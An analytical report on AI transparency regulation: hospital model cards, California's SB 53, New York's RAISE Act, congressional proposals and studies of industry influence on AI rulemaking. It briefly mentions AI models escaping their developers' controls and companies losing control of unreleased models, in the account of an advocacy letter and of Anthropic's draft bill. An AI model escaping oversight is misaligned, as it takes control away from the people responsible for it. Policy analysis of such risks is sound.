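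Many hospitals also lacked the means to check what vendors told them. In the American Hospital Association's 2023 survey of hospital technology, 65% of hospitals used predictive models, most of them from their record vendor. Of those hospitals, 61% had tested the models' accuracy on their own patients, and 44% had tested for bias. Hospitals with higher operating margins were more likely to test. The survey predates the federal list, so it shows how hospitals behaved without it. It also suggests that the hospitals least able to test a tool would have benefited most from the vendor's test results.

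ONC's other main argument was cost, because it thought the burden of compliance discouraged investment. *ONC Finalizes HTI-5 Deregulatory Rule to Cut $1.55B in Health IT Compliance* (Pennic, 2026) reports the projected savings from the final rule. ONC's *HTI-5 Proposed Rule Information Session* (2026) had estimated that the proposal would save each developer an average of 4,000 hours in the first year. Both figures cover all the changes to certification, most of them unrelated to AI, so they are weak evidence of what the 31 attributes cost. Much of a label's cost also comes at the start, when the vendor gathers the information, and vendors had already paid it by the time ONC removed the requirement.

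### Who is responsible now

ONC also argued that the safety of algorithms fell under the FDA and the federal rule against discrimination in healthcare. This leaves a gap for many tools, because clinical software can avoid FDA review if doctors can check its advice, an exemption that assumes someone has given them the relevant information. The FDA relaxed its disclosure guidance in January 2026, and in October ONC removed a requirement that had covered some of the same facts.

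The discrimination rule requires hospitals to make reasonable efforts to find out which of their decision tools use characteristics such as race, sex or age, and to reduce the risk of discrimination. The 31 attributes included whether a model used such characteristics as inputs. Hospitals still have to make these efforts but lose a guaranteed source of the information they need. They can ask the vendor, but the vendor no longer has to answer unless a contract requires it.

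The Regulatory Review proposes keeping the attributes as one part of continuous monitoring and requiring vendors to publish them in a machine-readable form. It is particularly concerned about generative tools, for which it says measured rates of made-up content still reach double digits. Machine-readable attributes would address ONC's complaint that the cards go unread, because a hospital's software could compare the vendor's stated performance with the tool's actual results each month and alert someone when the two diverged. The hospital would need staff to record outcomes reliably.

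Nonalgorithmic gives an example of what such records can reveal. Medicare is testing AI in six states to help decide whether to approve certain treatments in advance. In Texas, the AI approved 62% of requests, according to records that the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, obtained through a lawsuit. Clinician review raised the share to 84%, which means clinicians approved about 58% of the requests the AI had not. The vendors earn part of their pay from savings on refused treatments.

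Nonalgorithmic presents this as the kind of fact the label was meant to reveal. The comparison is loose, because the attributes covered tools in certified record software, not Medicare's contractors, and no vendor's label would have included the 58% figure, which exists because someone kept both the AI's answer and the clinician's. The vendors' financial interest is closer to what the label covered, since the label named who had paid for a tool.

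Nonalgorithmic advises hospitals to require the 31 attributes in their purchase contracts and again with every update, and to keep records of the alerts that staff override. A large university hospital can probably insist on these terms, but a small rural hospital has much less bargaining power with its record vendor, as small banks do with the companies that sell them AI models. Under the federal rule, the small hospital received the same 31 attributes as the university hospital without having to know which questions to ask.

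## Disclosure laws for developers of the largest models, 2023 to 2026

While federal officials were removing the model card requirement for hospital software, California and New York were requiring similar documents from the companies that train the largest AI models. These companies had begun publishing such documents before any law required it. In July 2023 seven of them, including OpenAI, Google, Meta and Anthropic, promised the White House that they would test their models before release and publicly report what the models could and could not do. Several then published *safety frameworks*, in which a developer states which dangerous abilities it tests for and what it will do if a model has them. They also published *system cards*, longer versions of the model card that report test results for a new release.

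California's SB 53, which became law in September 2025, openly builds on these documents. In a finding reproduced in AGORA's database copy of the law, *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), the legislature says that major developers have made safety frameworks "an industry best practice", but that not all developers report enough or consistently, so reporting must be mandatory.

### SB 1047 and the veto

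California's Legislature had first passed a stricter bill in 2024, SB 1047, the *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act*. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection opened its analysis of the bill with a letter from current and former OpenAI employees, who complained that AI companies had only "weak obligations" to share what they knew about the risks.

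SB 1047 would have covered models that cost more than $100 million to train and used more than 10^26 calculations. Before training one, a developer would have had to write safety protocols and make sure it could shut the model down. Before release, it would have had to assess whether the model could cause mass casualties or comparable harm. The bill would have barred developers from releasing models that posed an unreasonable risk and required an outside auditor to check their compliance.

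Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill. He objected that covering only the largest models could give the public "a false sense of security", and that the bill ignored whether anyone used a model for something risky. But he wrote that California could not wait for a catastrophe before acting, and asked a group of academics and policy experts to propose something better. Their June 2025 report recommended transparency, incident reporting and independent evaluation. It compared AI developers to the tobacco companies, which had known that smoking caused cancer and concealed it.

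### How SB 53 lost its audits

SB 53 was the same senator's second attempt. Two staff analyses by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection show how the bill changed over the summer of 2025. *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025) describes the bill in July and the amendments that made it stricter. The committee's second analysis, from September, describes nearly the final text.

| Subject | SB 1047 (vetoed) | SB 53, July 2025 | SB 53, final |
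|---|---|---|---|
| Testing | Assess the risk before release, and do not release a model that poses an unreasonable one | Describe testing "in specific detail", including how far outsiders could reproduce the results | Describe how the company "approaches" testing and risk |
| Outside check | Third-party audits | Yearly audits from 2030 | State how far outside evaluators took part |
| Publication | Redacted records | Protocol and test results, including tests of models used only inside the company | Framework and summaries of results; summaries on internal use go to the state in confidence |
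| Incident reports | Within 72 hours | Within 15 days, including any theft of a model | Within 15 days, but a theft counts only if someone dies or is hurt |
| Redaction | Attorney general can ask for the full text | Developer explains what it removed and keeps the full text for five years | Same |
| Maximum penalty | 10% of the cost of computing power for training, 30% for repeat offences | $10 million | $1 million per violation |

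SB 53 penalizes developers for missing or inadequate documents, unreported incidents, and broken commitments, whereas SB 1047 would have penalized them when a model had caused harm or was about to. SB 53's penalties are small for the companies concerned, since its full publication duties apply only to developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue. A $1 million penalty is 0.2% of that amount. SB 1047 would have exposed the developer of the cheapest model it covered to a penalty of about $10 million for a first offence.

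The final text narrowed the rule on incident reports. Suppose a foreign intelligence service copies a model's *weights*, the numbers that make up the trained model, and can then run it without the developer's safeguards. The July text would have required the developer to tell the state within 15 days. The final text requires a report only if the theft leads to death or injury, by which time the warning would come too late to be of much use.

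Two changes, however, made the bill stricter. The July bill counted a risk as catastrophic if it threatened more than 100 people, and the final law lowered this to 50. The final law also requires a developer to comply with its published framework, while the July text required it only to write, implement and publish one.

### Who asked for the changes

The committee states that legislators narrowed the bill "to address opposition concerns", and its list of the results includes the removal of the audits, the lower penalty and the confidential treatment of internal-use assessments. This is stronger evidence of influence than exists in most cases, because the legislature's own staff gave the reason.

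The committee did not record who had asked for each change. But in a joint letter, the California Chamber of Commerce and two technology trade associations, CCIA and TechNet, thanked the bill's author for amendments that changed the level of detail in the safety framework and introduced summaries for transparency reports. These changes probably matter most to outside readers, because a summary of a test seldom contains enough to show whether the test was any good.

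The associations still opposed the bill unless legislators amended it further. Their main arguments were these:

- The law should depend on how risky a model is and not on how large its developer is. They quoted the governor's experts, who had warned that small companies can build influential and potentially dangerous models.
- Companies should not have to publish anything that would include trade secrets, which they thought a better protection than having to justify each redaction.
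- A fine of up to $1 million was excessive for a paperwork error, and companies should get at least 60 days to correct a violation.

The first argument is fair, although a small developer that crosses the computing threshold must still report incidents and may not mislead the public about catastrophic risk. The second is weak because, if a company could leave out a failed test without a note, a reader could not tell a redacted report from a complete one. The third has some merit for a missing release date but not for a false claim about safety, and the penalty depends on the severity of the violation, up to a maximum of $1 million. The final law kept the revenue threshold and the duty to explain redactions.

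Anthropic was the only developer of such models on the committee's list of supporters, which also included labour unions, AI safety groups and child-protection organisations. In its letter, Anthropic wrote that the bill would "formalize practices that Anthropic and many other frontier AI companies already follow". It also argued that without a law, companies might cut back their safety and disclosure programmes to compete, and that SB 53 would hold them all to the same standard.

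Both reasons can be true. Rules that match what a company already does cost it little and may cost its less careful rivals more. Anthropic also wrote that SB 53 put into practice the experts' principle of "trust but verify", which is a generous description of the version it endorsed. The amendments that removed the audits also added the confidential summaries on internal use that Anthropic mentions in its letter, so it was describing a bill that had already lost most of its means of verification.

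### Letting developers write their own standard

The committee noted that SB 53 "does not prescribe any particular standards" for what developers disclose. A developer must explain whether and how it manages catastrophic risk, and the state can then hold the developer to what it wrote.

There is a good case for basing the law on documents the developers already had. No agency in California had an accepted test for whether a model could help someone make a biological weapon, and a test written into a statute would soon be out of date. A voluntary promise also becomes much more useful once breaking it is illegal. If a company falsely says that outside experts tested its model, the attorney general no longer needs a theory of harm to act.

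A weakness of holding developers to their own published frameworks is that the most specific promises carry the most legal risk. Suppose one developer writes that before each release, ten biologists will try to plan a dangerous experiment with the model's help, and that it will delay the release if they do much better than with a search engine. A second developer writes that it "conducts appropriate evaluations". If neither runs the test with biologists, only the first has clearly broken its framework. Its lawyers will notice this, and the next version may be vaguer. SB 53 allows that if the company publishes the new version with a justification within 30 days.

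The law also refers to industry practice in several places. A framework must describe how the company uses "industry-consensus best practices", and the law encourages but does not require developers to disclose as much as those practices suggest. An existing system card counts as a transparency report if it contains the required items.

Smaller developers have to disclose little beyond what an ordinary product page would include. A company that trains a model above the computing threshold but earns less than $500 million must publish a report on its website that gives the site's address, a way to contact the company, and the model's release date, languages, types of output, intended uses and any restrictions.

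Starting from existing practice seems reasonable for a first law. The greater problem is that SB 53 gives no official the power to require more later. The July version of the bill would have let the attorney general update the definition of a covered developer, but under the final law the state's technology department can only recommend changes to the definitions. The legislature would have to pass another law to require a stricter description of testing.

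### New York before and after

New York's legislature passed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in June 2025, while California was still debating. The New York State Senate's first published version required a safety protocol to specify reasonable protections that would "appropriately reduce the risk of critical harm" if the company carried them out. A developer could therefore have published a complete and honest protocol and still have failed this requirement because the protections were inadequate. The act also banned the release of a model that would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm, according to the law firm Hunton's *New York Passes the Responsible AI Safety and Education Act*.

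Governor Kathy Hochul signed New York's frontier AI bill in December 2025 on the condition that legislators would amend it. According to DWT's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026), she objected that it imposed broad duties "without adequate specificity". The replacement, which she signed in March 2026, closely follows California's law. Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) calls it a substantial overhaul.

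| Subject | RAISE Act, December 2025 | RAISE Act, March 2026 | SB 53 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Releasing a dangerous model | Banned if the risk is unreasonable | No ban | No ban |
| Safety document | Must set out protections that would appropriately reduce risk | Must describe "in detail" how the company handles risk | Must describe how the company approaches risk |
| Maximum penalty | $10 million, then $30 million | $1 million, then $3 million | $1 million |
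| Incident reports | 72 hours | 72 hours | 15 days |
| Power to write further rules | Limited | Department of Financial Services | Very limited |

Hochul's complaint was partly right. "Reasonable" and "appropriately" leave a developer guessing, while the new text is a clear list of topics. But the text is clearer because it no longer addresses whether the protections are good enough. The legislature also borrowed California's finding about "industry best practice" almost word for word in the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*. The match proves where the wording came from, but not which companies, if any, persuaded the governor to ask for it.

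Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California Law* notes that the new law adopts California's $500 million revenue threshold and that enforcement will not begin until January 2027.

The remaining differences give New York stronger oversight. Its financial regulator has an office to supervise developers, funded by the largest of them, and may write further rules. The regulator could use that power to define "in detail", for example by requiring a company to name its tests and the results that would stop a release. In both states, confidential summaries about internal use are due every three months unless there is another schedule. The developer sets that schedule in California, while in New York the office has to agree to it.

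In May 2026 a bill in the New York Senate proposed adding third-party verification, according to the bill tracker Smith Moses (2026). The requirement would restore something like the audits that California dropped.

### Training data

California's AB 2013, passed in 2024, applies to far more companies and has no revenue threshold. Anyone who offers Californians a generative AI system released since the start of 2022 must post documentation about the data used to train it, according to the digest of the California Legislature's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act*. The law requires a high-level summary, so developers can describe their datasets in general terms, whereas the EU's template makes them list many of the websites they scraped.

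Elon Musk's company xAI sued California at the end of December 2025, days before the state's training-data disclosure law took effect, arguing among other things that the law would take its trade secrets without compensation. The law requires a high-level summary of the data, and the objection would be stronger if it required the exact mix of sources. But a high-level summary is too vague to tell an author whether a company used her book.

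### What an outsider can check

Outsiders such as journalists can check whether a developer published a framework, whether the report for a new model covers the risks named in the framework, and whether the company quietly weakened a threshold. Before SB 53, no developer had to publish a reason for such a change.

A reader can't check whether the tests took place as described or the results are right. The July version would have helped by requiring a developer to say how far outsiders could reproduce its assessments, how long outside evaluators had access to the model, and whether it had restricted what they could say. An evaluator's approval means much less after two days of access under a confidentiality agreement than after two months without one, and under the final law a reader may not be able to tell which kind of access the evaluator had.

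The state has little independent information either. Incident reports and internal-use summaries are exempt from California's public records law, and from 2027 the public will get a yearly report with the companies' names removed. A whistleblower could correct a false account, but the September amendments removed protections for contractors, including the outside testers who might notice a false claim.

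*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 companies on 100 yes-or-no questions about whether they disclose facts such as the source of their training data or the computing power they used. The average score was 40, down from 58 in 2024. IBM scored 95, while xAI and Midjourney scored 14. Part of the fall may come from harder questions and newly included companies. The index measures whether a company discloses something, not whether the disclosure is true, so a high score would not settle the problem of the unchecked test. But it is good evidence that voluntary disclosure can decline, which supports Anthropic's argument for a legal minimum. The scores date from before SB 53 took effect in January 2026, and they cover many facts that the law does not require companies to disclose.

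More than a dozen advocacy groups told Senate leaders in September 2026 that neither the public nor lawmakers had any "meaningful insight" into what the models could do or whether companies were keeping their own commitments. Their letter, published by Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026), also accused companies of not being fully open about losing control of unreleased models. The groups welcomed the companies' voluntary steps but wanted government standards and mandatory independent audits.

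### The proposals in Congress

Several federal proposals followed in 2026. They differ mainly in who decides what a developer must disclose and who checks it.

In September, Senators Chris Coons, Katie Britt, Brian Schatz and James Lankford introduced a bill that would have the Federal Trade Commission enforce disclosure duties on certain AI companies (Gold, 2026, *Senators move to force AI companies to disclose more*). Bloomberg Government's *AI Transparency Requirements Emerge as Congress Crafts Framework* describes what appears to be the same bill, under which the Commission would also set the requirements, together with NIST and other agencies. That would be a real change from SB 53, because an agency could then require every developer to answer the same questions. In an earlier letter, released by the Office of Senator Britt, the four senators called system cards "the closest equivalent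 to nutrition labels for AI models". Nutrition labels are stricter than system cards, however, because a food company can't choose which nutrients to list.

Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced the main House bill, the FRONTIER Act, in July. It would require large developers to publish transparency reports and undergo independent audits, according to the Washington Examiner's *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House*.

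On 16 October *Politico* published a draft bill that Anthropic had been circulating to members of Congress. The bill would go further than SB 53 by also requiring outside evaluators to assess developers' models and practices. *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* (Hashim, 2026) reports safety advocates' criticisms of the bill.

- Evaluators would need no licence and could certify themselves. Charlie Bullock of the legal research group LawAI expects them to compete by offering "the least bothersome audits available at the lowest possible price point".
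- To stop the release of a model, the Commerce Department would have to persuade a federal court, which would give no special weight to the department's view or the evaluators'. The court would have to consider the harm that blocking the model would do to its developer and users. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode pointed out that the draft did not tell the court to consider the harm of letting the release go ahead.
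- The Commerce Department could never set standards for evaluators or for what counts as a safe model.
- The draft would override state laws on the largest models, including SB 53 and the RAISE Act. FRONTIER would do this too, but Anthropic's draft would also stop state legislatures and courts from suspending a model because of catastrophic risk.

The criticism of the evaluators is the most serious for transparency. If evaluators share no common standard, a developer that can choose among them will be tempted to pick the most lenient, and the public would read the result as an independent finding. The complaint about the court is more debatable. A company might reasonably fear that officials would block its model for political reasons, and the department would presumably describe the danger when it asked for the order. But judges work from the factors in the statute, and this list includes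 only those that favor the company.

Under the draft, the government could step in only if the department showed an imminent risk of killing or injuring more than 50 people or causing over $1 billion in damage, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic Pitches AI Safety Bill to Lawmakers* (2026). California's SB 53 uses the same figures to define catastrophic risk, but there the definition determines which risks a developer has to write about.

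Anthropic's head of federal affairs, Anthony Cimino, replied that policymakers had asked the company to put ideas it had advocated for months into legislative language, and that the draft did not contain everything the company wanted. He called the wording on state laws "not precise enough" and promised to revise it. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, objects that by circulating a bill, a company tells legislators what it would accept, so they will treat the text as its position whatever it hopes to add later.

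The draft is consistent with Anthropic's letter to California a year earlier, which said that federal rules would be better than state ones but that the state should not wait for them. If Congress adopted the draft as written, it would override the state laws and end New York's power to write further rules. Hashim does say the draft has better provisions than FRONTIER's on companies' security, models that escape their controls and the use of AI to develop AI.

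Outsiders know very little about how companies use AI to build new models. In October, Americans for Responsible Innovation proposed requiring companies to disclose this (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Policy proposal would require firms to disclose how they use AI*). SB 53 and the RAISE Act require a developer's framework to cover the risks of using its own models internally, but the developer's regular assessments of those risks go only to the state.

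## Studies of industry influence on AI rules, 2024 to 2026

The record of one rulemaking can show that a trade association asked for a phrase and got it, but not how often that happens or whether other groups are as successful when they ask. Since 2024, several teams of researchers have looked for patterns across many cases by counting what commenters cite, interviewing policy experts and coding news reports. None of the teams studied definitions of transparency in particular, and each method has limits that would matter in such a study.

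### What commenters cite

In a November 2026 study, Tran and colleagues collected 40 US federal dockets on AI (a docket is the public file on a draft rule or a request for information). They kept only dockets that had led to some government response, such as guidance or a report. The dockets had drawn 13,698 comments. The researchers dropped comments shorter than two pages, most of them from individuals, and duplicates from mass campaigns, which left 2,664. They then used a language model to identify the sources each comment cited.

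| Commenter | Sources cited, compared with a business comment of the same length |
|---|---|
| University | 2.4 times as many |
| Civil society group | 2.3 times |
| Government body | 2.2 times |
| Trade association or coalition | 1.7 times |
| Individual | 0.6 times |

Businesses cited websites far more than research or law. Trade associations cited legal sources at about three times the businesses' rate, and Tran and colleagues suggest that companies write informally and leave the legal case to their associations. A company that submits a thinly sourced letter may therefore also be represented by a well-sourced one from its trade association.

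Tran and colleagues examined whether companies overwhelm regulators with information. The legal scholar Wendy Wagner calls this *information capture*, in which well-resourced participants gain an advantage through the volume of technical material they submit. The researchers found little evidence that comments alone have this effect.

That conclusion is sound for citations, but the method is poorly suited to measuring volume. Comparing comments of equal length excludes the effect of length, which could itself overwhelm an official. The researchers also left out reports appended to a letter. *Beyond Notice-and-Comment* (Holm and Goodwin, 2025) describes research in which organised interests submitted massive comments that seemed aimed at "packing the record" for later lawsuits. A lender that explains how its own model works may also give an official a great deal of technical information without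 citing anything.

The researchers expected businesses to cite their own work more than others do, but found no reliable difference. In this part of the analysis, 38 of the 779 commenters accounted for 55% of self-citation. These were organisations of several kinds, including 13 civil society groups.

### Why citations do not measure influence

A count of sources measures what a commenter supplied but not how the agency used it. Many requests about definitions need no sources. For example, the Bank Policy Institute was arguing about wording when it asked NIST to judge whether groups of users, rather than individuals, could understand an explanation. Tran and colleagues say they do not know what effect the citations had, partly because many of the dockets have not led to a regulation.

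Counting an agency's citations to comments is an unreliable way to measure commenters' influence. A citation in a final rule shows that the agency read the comment, but Alexander Love, whose work Tran and colleagues summarise, examined 854 federal rules from 2017 to 2023 and found that about two thirds of agencies' citations to comments came with no change to the binding text.

*Who Really Shapes SEC Rules?*, published on the CLS Blue Sky Blog, describes a similar gap in a study of rules at the Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates US financial markets. The agency cited letters from experts far more often than their influence on the final rule would predict. The views of firms that met with the agency were about 7 percentage points more likely to align with its proposals. About 15% of firms' responses came with a meeting, compared with 1% of those from retail investors. In some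 cases the agreement may have led to the meeting, because officials may be more willing to meet firms they already agree with.

Older research is mixed on who influences final rules. Early studies found little evidence that business had disproportionate influence. Susan Webb Yackee and colleagues later found that agencies do respond to comments and that well-resourced commenters, especially businesses, have more influence on final rules. More recent studies that used software to process large numbers of comments found weak links at best between what commenters request and what final rules contain. The method may explain some of the difference, since software can easily miss a small change of wording that matters.

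### Following each duty into the final rule

*Who Gets Heeded?* (Fan and Yao, 2026) came closer to measuring influence. It covered 36 rulemakings by the US Environmental Protection Agency and 70,075 comments, using software to split each draft into separate duties, such as a deadline or a reporting requirement. The software matched comments to the duties they addressed, then sorted each duty by whether the agency had left it alone, edited it, changed its substance or dropped it.

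The agency revised 69% of the duties that at least five commenters addressed and 51.5% of the rest. Within any one rulemaking, this link was too weak to distinguish from chance, so the gap probably arises partly because contested rules change more overall. Opposition also made no clear difference, as the agency revised 62% of the duties that someone opposed and 68% of those that someone supported.

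The agency revised 51.5% of the duties that few people or nobody had commented on. This figure matters most for interpreting the AI cases. If an agency changes a clause after a company objects to it, that is weak evidence that the objection worked, unless the change goes in the direction the company wanted.

Matched comments addressed only 684 of the 12,243 proposed duties. Even if the agency had revised all 684, roughly nine in ten of its revisions would still have been to duties that no matched comment mentioned. Some comments on those duties may be missing from the data, because many organisations send their letters as attachments and Fan and Yao recovered the text of only a sample of these. Their data also exclude private meetings.

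The software compared the wording of draft and final duties and classed 58 of the most discussed duties as merely edited. The researchers then read 150 pairs of draft and final duties, asking whether a regulated party would have to behave differently under the new text. After this check, the number classed as merely edited fell to 15.

This kind of error would be severe for definitions. NIST's change from "outputs" to "outputs and/or processes" made reasons for individual decisions optional, but it added only a few characters, so software would probably classify it as an edit. The US Senate committee changed a single word in the clause on clinical software, replacing "solely" with "primarily".

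Fan and Yao also found that organisations had dominated the discussion of 87% of the duties that the agency merely edited, but only 57% of those whose substance it changed. This finding is less reliable because they had to guess from a comment's title whether an organisation had sent it. Under a stricter method, organisations made up most of the commenters on only 4 of 111 duties.

### What experts and news reports can show

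The people Wei and colleagues interviewed thought other channels of influence mattered more than comments. The researchers held 17 interviews in January and February 2024 with people from government, universities, think tanks and advocacy groups, none of whom worked at the time for a company that develops general-purpose AI.

Wei and colleagues sort capture by its result, which can be weak rules, uneven enforcement or a badly designed regulator. They also sort it by its channel. Some channels reach officials directly: lobbying, incentives such as donations and jobs, control over information, and shared background or admiration. Others run through academics, the media or private auditors. The experts named these channels most often:

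- agenda-setting, meaning influence over which problems and solutions officials consider (15 of 17 interviews);
- advocacy, such as private meetings and dinners (13);
- influence over academic research (10);
- information management, mostly the withholding of facts about models (9);
- the status of technology executives, and influence over the media (7 each).

Only one expert mentioned the flooding of officials with information, which fits Tran and colleagues' result. Most did not think US policy on general-purpose AI had already been captured. They worried mainly about weak rules or none, whereas in the classic theory of capture, established companies seek strict rules to keep out competitors.

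On agenda-setting, the experts were concerned that companies' own safety policies, such as the one Anthropic published in 2023, would set the terms for regulation. About a year and a half later, California based SB 53 on such documents. The experts were right that company practice could shape law, but it does not follow that SB 53 is worse than the law the state would otherwise have passed.

The counts are limited evidence of industry influence. The interviewers showed each expert a table of possible channels before asking which were important, so the answers partly reflect the table. The 17 experts, chosen through lists, searches and referrals, are not a random sample. Most importantly, a count of 15 means that 15 experts thought a channel mattered, which does not measure how much it changed any text.

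Congressional hearings are one record of agenda-setting. *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI* (2026) examines the ideas about AI that speakers shared in six hearings of a Senate subcommittee, which included 21 witnesses and 15 hours of testimony. It concentrates on ideas based on existing visions of technological progress or on industry's view of the public interest. That focus is reasonable for describing such ideas, but it cannot show how common they were compared with others.

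Birhane and colleagues listed 27 mechanisms of capture in five groups, ranging from lobbying and bribery to hyping technology, and looked for them in 100 news articles. They found 249 instances, and only 11 articles contained none.

These results may not show that capture is nearly everywhere, because they depended heavily on which of two sources the articles came from. The researchers had shared 25 of the articles in a private discussion forum. They chose the other 75, all Reuters reports from around the time of three international AI summits, through a systematic search.

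| Found in | 25 articles the researchers had collected | 75 Reuters articles |
|---|---|---|
| Lobbying | 40% | 3% |
| Officials moving to industry, or the reverse | 24% | 5% |
| The argument that regulation is "red tape" | 28% | 11% |
| The argument that regulation stifles innovation | 24% | 13% |

The thirteenfold difference between the lobbying figures comes from how each set of articles was put together, not from how common lobbying is in each setting. A third set would give a different figure.

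The researchers also cannot say how often capture occurs, because they started from news articles rather than from a list of AI rules that they could check for capture. Journalists write about disputes and scandals more than about uneventful rules. A private meeting that nobody learned of would not appear, while one well-known deal could appear in several articles. The list of mechanisms is also broad enough to include breaches of copyright or privacy law, though a company can break a law without influencing its wording. No article had to meet Carpenter's standard of proof.

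The coding also involved judgement. Two people read each article, then settled their differences by discussion. Before discussion, they had chosen exactly the same mechanisms for 21 articles and had none in common for 35. Birhane and colleagues state that their study does not seek to quantify the extent of capture, but it is useful as a catalogue of tactics. The European standards committee is an example of two of these tactics, standard-setting by consortia and direct involvement in rulemaking.

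### Writing an explainability rule without lobbyists

*Regulating Explainability in Machine Learning Applications* (Nahar, Rowlett and colleagues, 2024) describes a ten-week study in which two undergraduates, one with a background in policy and one in computing, worked together on a rule for explaining AI decisions. In each round, the policy student drafted the rule, and the computing student built an example application and wrote an explanation meant to satisfy the draft, with evidence. The two then judged the result with a team of supervisors and began again. Part of the aim was to see whether a poor explanation could pass.

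The early drafts failed in ways officials would recognise. One required a plain-language account of a medical tool's "step-by-step decision-making process", but it was unclear what would comply. Another required confidence scores, and the computing side asked whether that meant the model's confidence in its prediction, a score from the explanation tool, or the model's accuracy. The policy student then deferred to "industry best practices", nearly the same phrase California used in SB 53, but the field had no agreed practices.

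One draft limited explanations to three lines of 12-point type. The computing side could not fit everything it thought people needed into that space, and the policy student dropped the limit because it made the explanations worse. Later explanations were longer but easier to understand. This is relevant to the Federal Reserve Board's advice about four reasons, although the experiment did not test the two lengths on borrowers.

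In the sixth week, the team began asking how developers could show that people did not misunderstand an explanation. Later drafts required developers to identify each audience and purpose and to provide evidence, including studies with human participants, that the explanation worked for them. Under such a rule, a bank might give people sample refusal letters and count how many could name the fact they should check. NIST, the FDA and the CFPB did not go as far as requiring such a test.

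The rule would still need care, because a developer that may choose the audience can choose an easy one, as NIST's phrase "the intended consumer(s)" allows. The team also preferred an explanation of a heart-disease prediction that showed cholesterol as well as age and sex, because patients can do something about cholesterol. This helps patients, but a developer who knows that examiners like changeable factors has a reason to play down the others.

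One pair of students wrote the drafts with expert supervision. They did not produce a final policy, and no company had money at stake. The drafts show that testable wording can be written, but not that it would stay intact through a comment period.

The experiment is useful here because it involved no company. The computing student had no product to protect, yet she objected to vague terms and rigid formats much as companies did in their letters to NIST. A company's complaint that a term is unclear is therefore poor evidence of self-interest, and the alternative it proposes is better evidence. The computing side in the experiment also suggested ways to expand the rule, whereas most of the industry requests in the earlier cases would have narrowed the rules.

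### What a study of definitions would need to compare

A researcher could apply Fan and Yao's method to transparency rules by splitting each definition into parts: who receives the information, what it covers, when it arrives, how accurate it must be, and what the firm may withhold. She would then trace each part from the earliest available text to the final one. The earliest text matters because officials may narrow a definition before anyone comments on it publicly, as New York City officials did.

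Human coders would have to judge the changes, and they should not know who had asked for them. Fan and Yao's question would need rewording, since a definition can change what a rejected applicant learns while barely changing the firm's routine. The coders would ask whether a change let the applicant find an error or contest a decision that she could not have before, or took that ability away.

*When Will They Listen?*, a study of economically important US rules, reports that agencies made changes on 42% of the issues commenters raised. Requests to clarify language succeeded more than half the time, and requests for substantive changes much less often. Studies of industry influence on AI rules could not rely on this distinction, because clarification and substance overlap in a definition. When Colorado's draft explained "de minimis" by reference to a substantial factor, it both clarified the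 term and excluded some decisions from the law.

Software would be more useful for sorting the requests. *Traceable by Design* (Bertaglia, Gui and colleagues, 2026) used a language model to list the topics in 4,322 submissions to an EU consultation on online consumer protection, with exact quotations as evidence. Because the list was open, the model also found concerns that a fixed list would have missed. This matters because firms often contest definitions under headings such as cost, trade secrets or human review.

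A researcher would also need requests that failed and requests from people other than firms. Two papers on US rulemaking suggest ways to organise these requests. *Policy Influence* groups commenters into coalitions and records by hand whether each got the outcome it sought. *Inequality in Agency Rulemaking* (2024) compares similar organisations, such as banks with other banks, which helps separate the effect of wealth from that of being a business. If large and small banks asked for different wording and the large ones usually got theirs, that would be better evidence of the effect of wealth than a comparison of banks with charities.

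Counts of consultation responses are an imperfect measure of industry influence, because who writes depends partly on how a government asks. *Lost in Translation* (2025) examines consultations on AI in three countries and finds that the mix of respondents varied considerably with outreach and design. In Australia, individuals sent 36% of the responses and firms sent 24%. A convenient selection of responses can also mislead. In 2023 BBB National Programs, a non-profit that runs accountability programmes for companies, read a sample of the comments on a federal inquiry into AI accountability. Its article for IAPP reported "overwhelming consensus" on several points, including that self-regulation is preferable to government standard-setting. The organisation had submitted a comment itself, and the article doesn't give the size of the sample or explain how it was chosen.

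Even a careful study would have few cases, because only a handful of governments have defined transparency duties in detail and the working drafts of the European standards are not public. The best material currently comes from Colorado, where there are two public drafts and letters from both the US Chamber of Commerce and EPIC. Once the final rules appear, a researcher could check which requests about naming data sources, disclosing scores and presuming influence the department accepted and which it refused.
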